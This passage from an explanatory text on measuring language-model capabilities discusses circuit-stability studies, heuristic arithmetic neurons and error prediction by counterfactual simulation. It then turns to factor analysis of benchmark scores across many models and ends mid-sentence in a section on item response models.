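Stability also doesn't show that a circuit computes the right answer. Model B from the earlier example, which always drops the carry, could have a stable circuit, while model A's circuit would change whenever the model switched to its shortcut. Anyone who judged the two by stability alone would prefer B, even though only A contains a sound procedure.

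### Sixty-four kinds of addition problem

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, which has about 79,000 edges, on sums in which each number had between one and eight digits. That gives 64 combinations of lengths. With α set at 0.6, the 64 soft circuits fell into about five groups:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

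The number of groups depends heavily on α. At 0.4 there is only one, and as α approaches 1 every combination forms its own group. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so the chosen threshold is near the start of a range where the number of groups rises fast. However, Sun also plotted the circuits on a two-dimensional map that doesn't use α, and the same five groups were well separated.

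Two circuits that are each equivalent to a third aren't necessarily equivalent to each other. If circuits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, and so do circuits 2 and 3, the correlation between 1 and 3 could be as low as −0.28. A group built from a chain of equivalent pairs may therefore contain quite different circuits.

Sun then measured Gemma's accuracy on 1,000 sums of each kind. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that used this fact should do equally well whichever number comes first. Gemma tended to do better when the longer number came first, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring kinds in different groups, for example when the first number stayed at six digits and the second went from six to seven.

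Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly. Sun fitted an exponential curve to the results for numbers of equal length, and it explained over 99% of the variation. But the curve had three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight points, so it would probably have matched any smooth decline.

Sun found a correlation between circuits and errors and calls it a "potential causal link", but did not alter the circuits to see whether the errors changed. A longer second number might make a sum harder and also change which edges matter, without either change causing the other. Sun notes that researchers could also divide addition into sums with and without carrying. That division would separate model A's two procedures, but Sun didn't use it in the experiment.

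A lower correlation also may not mean a different mechanism, because Spearman's correlation gives every edge's rank the same weight, including the many edges that have almost no effect. Overlap between ordinary circuits is weak evidence of whether they share a mechanism, too. Rai and colleagues studied variants of the same task and found a median overlap of 0.45 between circuits that failed on each other's variant, and 0.54 between circuits that worked on each other's variant.

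### Tasks on which the circuit ought to change

Sun's second experiment tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so "not (not True)" means the same as "not not True". But the model's soft circuits differed significantly between expressions with and without brackets. When Sun added brackets, the model's accuracy fell by 40% and it often changed its answer.

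Brackets can change an expression's value once it also contains "and". For example, "not (False and False)" is true, but "not False and False" is false because "not" applies first, so a sound method should treat the two expressions differently. The model's circuits again differed between expressions with and without brackets, but its accuracy hardly changed. Since the circuits changed on both tasks and the model failed on only one, a researcher can learn little from a change of circuit without already knowing which differences between inputs should matter.

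Sun also reports that asking two larger models to write out their reasoning made their circuits more stable on true-or-false statements about sport. The experiment's subtasks were random portions of the same dataset, so it tested how much a circuit varies between samples, not whether it stays the same when the kind of question changes.

### Arithmetic by narrow rules

Sun's groups do not show what the parts of a circuit compute. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four open models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

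The researchers plotted when each of these neurons was active and compared the pattern with a list of simple rules. One neuron was most active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even, when the result ended in a certain digit, or when the two numbers were equal. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule applied to more than 60% of the inputs that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

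Several rules together can determine an answer that no single rule can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would leave only 158. In the network, each active neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles the separate paths for rough size and last digit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

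Two ablation experiments supported the account. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. In the second, for each problem, they removed neurons belonging to several of the rules that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons chosen at random from other rules, which is the expected result if the model combines many weak rules.

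The second experiment also gives some evidence that the model had no complete procedure in reserve. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer from Pythia-6.9B brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. If a separate procedure could take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, some accuracy should have remained. However, the test can't rule out a dormant procedure that shared those neurons, because removing them would have disabled it too.

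To find out why Llama3-8B sometimes failed, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so the failures didn't seem to come from too few rules covering them, as the researchers had suspected. However, the neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost on those problems. In terms of the accuracy formula, this looks more like low success when used than a low use rate. The evidence is thin because the difference was slight and the total can be low either because a neuron favours the right answer too weakly or because it doesn't activate on a problem its rule covers. The second case would be a failure of use at the level of a single neuron.

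Finding that a model does arithmetic with a bag of rules does not show how accurate it is. All four models had such a bag, but on addition with numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% right, Pythia-6.9B 30% and GPT-J 23%. A bag of rules can be very reliable within the range its rules cover.

The rules are more general than a memorised table because they can combine to answer a sum that never appeared in training. Unlike the column method taught in schools, which works on numbers of any length, they should fail on sums far outside the training range. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 would not contribute to a result near 5,000. This limit is inferred from the mechanism, as Nikankin and colleagues did not test where the rules stop working. They also studied only models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might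 learn something closer to the column method.

### Checking the intermediate steps on new inputs

If researchers know which steps a model takes when it answers correctly, they can check whether it takes the same steps on an unfamiliar input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict which answers will be wrong. The method starts with a description of the steps. For example, to decide whether a price falls within a range, a model could compare the price with the lower and upper limits and answer "yes" if the price passes both comparisons.

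They then locate the result of each comparison with an interchange intervention, a form of patching. Suppose they ask the model whether $8 is between $5 and $10, then ask the same about $3 in a second run. $8 is above the lower limit, but $3 isn't. If they copy the part of the network's activation that holds the result of the lower-limit comparison from the second run into the first, the first answer should change from "yes" to "no".

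The copied part is usually a set of directions in activation space:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base is the activation in the run that receives the copy, and r_source is the activation in the run that supplies it. The term with QᵀQ keeps the part of r_source that lies along the chosen directions, and the term with I − QᵀQ keeps the rest of r_base. If r_base is (3, 5), r_source is (1, 9), and Q picks out the second number, the result is (3, 9). Huang and colleagues train Q on thousands of pairs until the swaps produce the answers the description predicts.

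Counterfactual simulation estimates how likely a model's answer to a new question is to be right. It copies the located value from the run on that question into runs on several questions that the model is known to have answered correctly. In the indirect-object task, the value records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the model gives the first name on a new prompt, copying that value should make it give the first name on the other prompts too. The more often this works, the higher the estimate.

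They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, each under two changes that lowered the model's accuracy without altering the task. The table shows one change per task and compares the method with the model's own confidence, using the best version of each. AUC-ROC is the AUROC used earlier for reasoning steps, but here on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

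| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC, confidence | AUC-ROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects | Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
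| Obey an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report an average gain in AUC-ROC of 13.84% over earlier baselines, but do not say whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. The advantage depended on how much the change lowered accuracy. When the worked examples came from Vietnam, the model still named 89% of countries correctly, and confidence predicted its errors as well as the simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, confidence became much less informative but the simulation did not.

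The method works only if someone can describe the steps of a capability, because otherwise there is no value to look for. Earlier research had worked out the main steps for prices and indirect objects. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, and the only step that Huang and colleagues could use for all of them was choosing the position of an option. On unaltered MMLU questions, none of their methods beat the model's confidence. Even a good prediction there would show only that the model had chosen an option in its usual way, not that it had applied a capability for algebra. The search for directions also assumes that the network stores the value linearly, which may not be true.

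The prediction also doesn't fully separate whether the model used the mechanism from whether it answered correctly. If the copied value has no consistent effect, the usual mechanism probably didn't determine the answer. But the model might compute the wrong value and act on it. The swap would then reproduce the wrong answer and score well, at least when researchers take the expected result from the model's own output. The model can also answer correctly without computing the value. In the price task, it may skip the upper limit once it finds that the price is below the lower one.

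Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an exception in models trained on strings of brackets. Whether a model showed certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones, even when it didn't use those patterns to apply the rule. Such patterns may help an evaluator predict errors, but they do not identify the mechanism that produced an answer.

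### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

A published description of a mechanism can also be too narrow. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small appears to follow this algorithm: find the names, discard any that are repeated, and output the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts that leave the algorithm without an answer. Some of these prompts added "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store, before John gives the drink. This repeats both names, so the algorithm should discard both.

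The model still preferred "Mary", but its average logit difference fell from 3.484 to 2.118. A difference of 2.118 means the right name gets about 89% of the probability shared by the two names. That share was about 77% on prompts where the right name appeared three times. The table compares the full model with the original circuit and with a new circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for each kind of altered prompt.

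| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name once | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Right name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit outperformed the model on the altered prompts only because of how the researchers tested it. They replaced every path outside the circuit with averages, which removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated but kept the signal that "John" was. The heads that suppress repeated names could therefore suppress only "John", the incorrect answer. In the full model, one of these heads divided its attention about equally between the two names. Someone who studied the circuit alone would have overestimated how robust the capability is.

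The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. They added 10 edges to the original 110 for the second appearance of the right name and another 10 for the third. The added edges carry the signal that the right name is repeated, which makes the model more likely to suppress it. Including them made the circuits less accurate but more faithful.

The mechanism was stable by most measures of overlap, since every head and at least 85% of the edges stayed the same. Yet the model's preference for the right name weakened as that name appeared more often. Both the model and the new circuit also did better when the right name came first, which Nainani and colleagues traced partly to a head that mostly attends to whichever name appears first. The capability therefore extends further than the simple algorithm implies, but it relies on the order of the names, which has nothing to do with who gave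 the drink to whom.

### Changed circuits with an intact capability

Attention heads can also keep their general role while the signals between them change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time in three models and found families of circuits rather than a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, one induction head worked almost identically whichever name came first, while one name mover had the same role in both orders but received very different input signals.

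Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined two models that rate sentences. Renaming a field in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", lowered the overlap between circuits' edges by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instruction did. The overlap between components was higher, above 45% in every case. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same data shared only 65–80% of their edges. Researchers need such a baseline to attribute a difference between subtasks to the model, but Sun's 64 circuits came from a single search for each kind of sum.

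*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited and each may trigger a different circuit. If so, nearly every capability would look like a set of separate circuits for different inputs when researchers compare individual edges. Researchers can avoid this problem by swapping activations between inputs, the test suggested earlier for duplicate circuits.

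*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for subject–verb agreement by copying its activations between different sentence templates. This usually controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, and the circuit also worked for 36 held-out pairs of verbs. It stopped working when the researchers put an adverb before the verb, as in "The keys on the cabinet usually are". This is a limit of the circuit, but another part of the model may handle adverbs. If the model still chooses the right verb in such sentences, it has kept the capability but uses a different mechanism. If it makes mistakes, the missing circuit is a likely cause, and restoring the circuit's activations in those sentences would test that explanation.

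## Factors extracted from the scores of many models

Circuit analysis requires access to a model's internals, and researchers have to repeat it for every new model. Latent-factor models need only benchmark scores, but from many language models. Researchers infer variables from those scores, and the latent-factor definition of a capability is one of these variables.

Psychologists have inferred latent factors from people's test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed a general factor to explain this. Researchers who apply the method to language models have found one factor in some studies and eight in another. The largest factor tends to correlate with model size, which raises doubts about whether it is a capability.

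### The factor model

The basic equation is

x = Λθ + ε

Here x lists one language model's scores on a set of tests, with each test's scores standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the language models. θ lists the language model's levels on a few latent factors. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. ε is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as luck or the effect of an unusual answer format. If a test has a loading of 0.8 on the only factor, a language model one standard deviation above average on that factor should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test.

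Nobody observes Λ or θ, so researchers estimate them from the correlations between tests. They usually assume that the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and that the unexplained parts are unrelated to the factors and to each other. The table of correlations, R, is then

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains only each test's unexplained variance. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on three tests would produce correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Researchers work in the opposite direction, from the correlations to the loadings. One common method, principal axis factoring, minimises the squared differences between the two sides of the equation. Another, maximum likelihood, picks the loadings that make the observed scores most probable.

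The sum of a test's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. A test with a single loading of 0.8 has a communality of 0.64, and the other 0.36 is specific to that test.

In exploratory factor analysis, any test may load on any factor. In confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which tests should depend on which factor, set the other loadings to zero, and check whether the equation still fits the scores.

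The scores in x are ordinary accuracies, so the equation has no separate terms for use rate and success when used.

### Choosing how many factors to keep

Researchers must choose how many factors to keep, usually using eigenvalues. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in scores it accounts for, in units of a single test's variance. Kaiser's rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor below that accounts for less variance than one test. In parallel analysis, researchers generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. Other researchers add factors until they explain a chosen share of the variance, or balance fit against simplicity. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the number of factors depends on the rule as much as on the data.

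Some researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. PCA has no ε, so it doesn't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. If ten tests were uncorrelated, factor analysis would find no common factor, but PCA would still return ten components, each with 10% of the variance. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer factor analysis because a single test with unusual, highly variable scores can dominate a principal component.

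Factor analysis and principal component analysis also produce percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. A single factor explains 50% of the total variance in the scores and 100% of the common variance, which is the variance the tests share. The first principal component explains 55% of the total variance.

### The rotation problem

Anyone who keeps two or more factors also has to decide which way they point. The loadings are like coordinates on a map, and turning the axes changes every coordinate without moving any of the places. If T is a rotation, TTᵀ is the identity matrix, so

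(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The rotated loadings therefore predict exactly the same correlations. The next table shows three invented tests before and after a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Test | Loadings before | Loadings after |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Vocabulary | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Word problems | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.8, 0) |

The rotation leaves algebra's communality at 0.64, since 0.8² and 0.57² + 0.57² are equal apart from rounding. Algebra's correlation with word problems also stays at 0.8 × 0.57 ≈ 0.45. But the two sets of factors suggest different capabilities. Before the rotation, the factors look like calculation and language, and word problems need both. Afterwards, the first factor looks like general ability, because all three tests load on it, and the second separates algebra from vocabulary. The first factor's share of the common variance also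 rises from 50% to 67%, so the size of a general factor depends partly on the choice of axes.

Researchers usually choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read. Varimax, for example, favors axes on which each test loads strongly on few factors and weakly on the others. Oblimin does something similar but lets the factors correlate. A simple pattern of loadings is not evidence that the language models' abilities divide into those factors. A single factor can't be rotated, but its meaning is still uncertain.

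### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The scores had an average correlation of 0.56. A rule that balances fit and simplicity suggested three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. After an oblimin rotation, the three factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models' capabilities are not monolithic.

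Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), a difference that a single general factor would have hidden. However, the factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. The researchers expected this from such a small sample, and they checked the result with a Bayesian method that works better with few language models. It produced three similar factors.

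The three-factor result is also more compatible with a strong general factor than it looks. The average correlation among the 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the total variance. The rotation spread that variance over three factors.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) started from a theory of human abilities. The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how they reduced 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard to 591 models by removing redundant ones. They assigned the tests in advance to abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but no factor model that grouped the tests this way fitted acceptably. They settled on a general factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", and a second factor for reading, writing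 and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. They aimed to predict performance rather than to name abilities. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

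Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which explained more than 90% of the component's variation (R² > 0.9). Families differed in how much they gained from the same amount of computation. It was therefore unclear whether the first component measured a model's ability or the resources used to train it.

### One factor or eight

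Maimon and colleagues used a wider range of tests, scoring 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 proposed names for the factors from short descriptions of the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include "domain QA", "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning".

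Some tasks of the same type loaded on different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA both test question answering, but TriviaQA loaded on long-document comprehension and GPQA on graduate-level reasoning. Two models with nearly identical ratings from human users, 1322 and 1316, had quite different profiles across the eight factors. If the profiles are accurate, a single ranking omits differences that matter to someone choosing a model. Maimon and colleagues report that the structure held when they varied the tasks and models, but they do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

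Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the opposite with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Scores like these mostly rank models from weaker to stronger and give an evaluator little help in working out which capability a model lacks.

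Zhu's study suggests that the two results conflict less than they appear to. It used 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, the economic ones, imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both supported a single factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted these scores better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

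Since the scores have a variance of 1, that gain is only about 4% of a benchmark's variance. It appeared with linear prediction methods, which worked best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. But the three factors also improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks. So the scores seem to contain some information beyond the general factor, even though the usual rules would discard it.

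### The general factor and model size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor researchers have extracted from language models' scores is a proxy for model size, and that they have mistaken it for an ability. Children's scores in reading and arithmetic rise together partly because older children do better at both. A psychologist who tested children of all ages and ignored age might mistake the effect of age for an ability in the same way.

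He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. An ordinary factor model with five factors had one that carried 72% of the common variance. The number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then fitted what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores:

θ = w · log n + e

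x = Λθ + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w contains the effect of size on each factor, and e is the part of each factor that size doesn't explain. He also transformed each accuracy a, because accuracy can't rise in a straight line for ever:

a′ = log[(a − c) / (1 − a)]

where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. The transformation stretches differences near the ceiling. On a task with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% changes a′ by 1.7, nearly as much as a rise from 75% to 95%.

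| Factor model | RMSEA | Common variance in the largest factors | R² of those factors with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, no size term | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed scores, no size term | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed scores, size term | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

RMSEA measures how far the fitted correlations are from the observed ones, so lower is better. Adding size made RMSEA slightly worse on both the original and the transformed scores, but it improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Kearns prefers the structured version because of these criteria. The improvement in the criteria shows that size helps to predict the scores, which earlier work had already established.

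Kearns's results don't support his conclusion that including model size reveals the general factor to be an illusion. The dominant factor split into three when he transformed the scores, before he added size, and adding size barely changed the factors' shares. The three large factors also still correlated with model size in the final version.

A simpler check in the thesis suggests that size explains part of the general factor but not most of it. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 tasks. But parameter count is only one measure of scale. Models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, which could account for some of the remaining correlation.

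Kearns also compared how well the methods predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis. He fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns also extracted the components from the original scores but the factors from the transformed ones. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is further evidence that scores contain information about models that their size does not.

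Developers of many recent models don't publish their size, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the effect of date from every benchmark and extracted three factors again. The first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points from 74.5%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a date effect. Zhu doesn't treat the removed part as an error, because newer models really are more capable.

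A factor that correlates with model size or release date may still be an ability, since larger models may have more of some general capacity, just as older children have more knowledge. But the factor can't show whether a high algebra score came from that capacity or from a specific skill that also improves with size.

### Inferring an order among the factors

If factors are capabilities, one may depend on another. For example, a model might need to be able to follow instructions before it can do well on mathematics tests. An ordinary factor model can show that two factors are correlated, but not which one influences the other.

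Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to infer that direction. They treat benchmark scores as linear combinations of a few factors that causally influence one another. They also control for the base model behind each fine-tuned version, because versions of a strong base model may do well on both instruction-following and mathematics even if neither skill affects the other. They infer a causal order from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematical reasoning.

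Their method uses the differences between base models, which in principle can also reduce the rotation problem. If the loadings are the same for every base model but the factors relate to each other differently, axes that suit one group of models will usually not suit the others. This works only if the loadings are the same, but a test might well draw on different abilities in different base models.

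Researchers could test the inferred order by fine-tuning models. If the order is right, fine-tuning that improves instruction-following should raise mathematics scores, but fine-tuning on mathematics alone should not improve instruction-following. Neither Haznitrama and colleagues nor Zhu tested the order in their later analyses. Kearns, whose factor model is purely observational, suggests intervening on the circuits linked to a capability to test whether that capability causes the scores.

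### Related models and contaminated tests

Factor analysis treats each language model as a separate member of a population, like a person in a survey, but developers build models from one another and from the same data. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues, and Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 distinct architectures. If one developer trains a whole family of models on extra code, their coding scores may rise together and produce a factor that reflects the developer's choice of data. Developers may also release only the models that did well in internal tests, so the published ones are not a random sample.

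Researchers can remove near-duplicate models, as Ilić and Gignac did, or repeat the analysis with one entry per base model, which Zhu planned as a check. Tests have also correlated positively on average in quite different collections of models, with mean correlations of 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, 0.64 in Kearns's and 0.79 in Zhu's. Relatedness between models is a more serious problem for small factors, which may depend on a few families, and for studies that estimate many loadings, such as that of Maimon and colleagues, who estimated 352 loadings from 60 models.

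A model may also have seen a test's questions during training. If this affects only one test, the extra marks mostly go into ε, so the factor model limits the distortion in a way that PCA can't. This doesn't work if developers train on questions from several tests at once, because scores on those tests then rise together, just as they would from a shared ability. To distinguish the two, researchers would need new questions of the same kind that no model could have seen.

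### The choice of models and tests

The next table lists the main studies with the number of factors or components that each kept.

| Study | Models | Tests | Number kept | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | Theory, then revised to fit |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | Quality of predictions |
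| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

The rule for choosing the number of factors can't be the only reason the results differ, because the same rule, parallel analysis, gave five factors for Kearns and one for Haznitrama and colleagues. A factor needs several related tests to define it, so a collection with only one test of visual reasoning can't produce a visual reasoning factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of figures. Scores on the picture version barely correlated with the average of the standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning (0.87).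 Only six models had scores on both visual tests, so this result only suggests a second factor.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explained 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, a higher share than in any of the studies above. The five benchmarks included the coding test HumanEval but not MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, so including MMLU-Pro would probably have made the general factor look weaker.

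The correlation between two tests also depends on the range of models. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.8 on a single factor, so their correlation is 0.64. If a researcher keeps only the stronger models, and this halves the variance of the factor, the correlation falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.36) ≈ 0.47, even though the tests and the ability behind them haven't changed. Ruan and colleagues warn that their kind of analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks.

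As with circuits, one reply is that factors don't have to be unique if they predict well. For factors, this means predicting well on tests that weren't used to create them. The predictions by Ruan and colleagues and by Zhu partly meet that standard. But rotated factors make the same linear predictions as the original ones, so successful prediction doesn't show which set of axes corresponds to the capabilities.

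### Names given after the fact

Researchers usually name a factor after what its highest-loading tests have in common. Burnell and colleagues first labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require, but the loadings only partly matched these labels. Detecting toxic comments had a loading of 0.83 on their reasoning factor, compared with 0.46 for questions from a law school admission test and 0.40 and 0.28 for two deductive reasoning tasks. They suggest that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning. Someone who saw only the name "reasoning" would expect the factor to predict deductive reasoning better than it does.

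A factor may also reflect a benchmark more than an ability. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 858 individual questions from six benchmarks and finds that they largely group by benchmark. The paper calls one factor "misconception resistance" because questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, load on it most strongly. But questions from one benchmark also share a format and writing style, which could make their scores rise and fall together. To support the name, tests of false beliefs in other formats would have to load on the same factor.

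Maimon and colleagues reply that their labels play no part in the calculations, and report that different language models and prompts produced consistent names. A wrong label would therefore not change the factor scores, but it could still mislead someone who picks a model for "long-document comprehension" because of the label. The consistent names show that the list of tasks suggests a certain ability to readers, but not that the tested models used it.

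Naming the factors before the analysis would be a stronger test than naming them afterward, because the data could show that the predicted factors were wrong. Ilić and Gignac did this with abilities from the theory of human intelligence, and the structure they predicted did not fit the data.

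## Using factors to explain one model's answer to one question

The factors in these studies summarise a language model's results over whole tests. To explain why a model got one particular question wrong, researchers need an equation for single questions. Psychologists developed such equations for exams and call them item response models, an item being one question. A common version is

P(correct) = σ(a·θ − d)

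As before, θ lists the language model's abilities. The list a contains the weight of each ability for the question, and d is the question's difficulty. The product a·θ multiplies each ability by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5.

Suppose a word problem depends equally on reading and arithmetic, so a = (1, 1), and its difficulty d is 1. For a model with an ability of 2 in reading and 0 in arithmetic, a·θ − d = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the probability of a correct answer is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A second model, with 0 in reading and 2 in arithmetic, has the same probability. If both answer correctly, their answers don't show which ability each model relied on. A researcher might credit the first model's reading and the second model's arithmetic, but only because of how the models did on other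 questions. Rotating the axes, as in factor analysis, would change the abilities and the weights without changing these probabilities.

### Questions that need every skill

In this equation, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That is realistic for some tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of recognising a person, where a clear voice can compensate for a poor view of the face. It is less realistic for a word problem that nobody can solve without both understanding the story and doing the sum. For such a question, researchers can multiply the probabilities of meeting each requirement:

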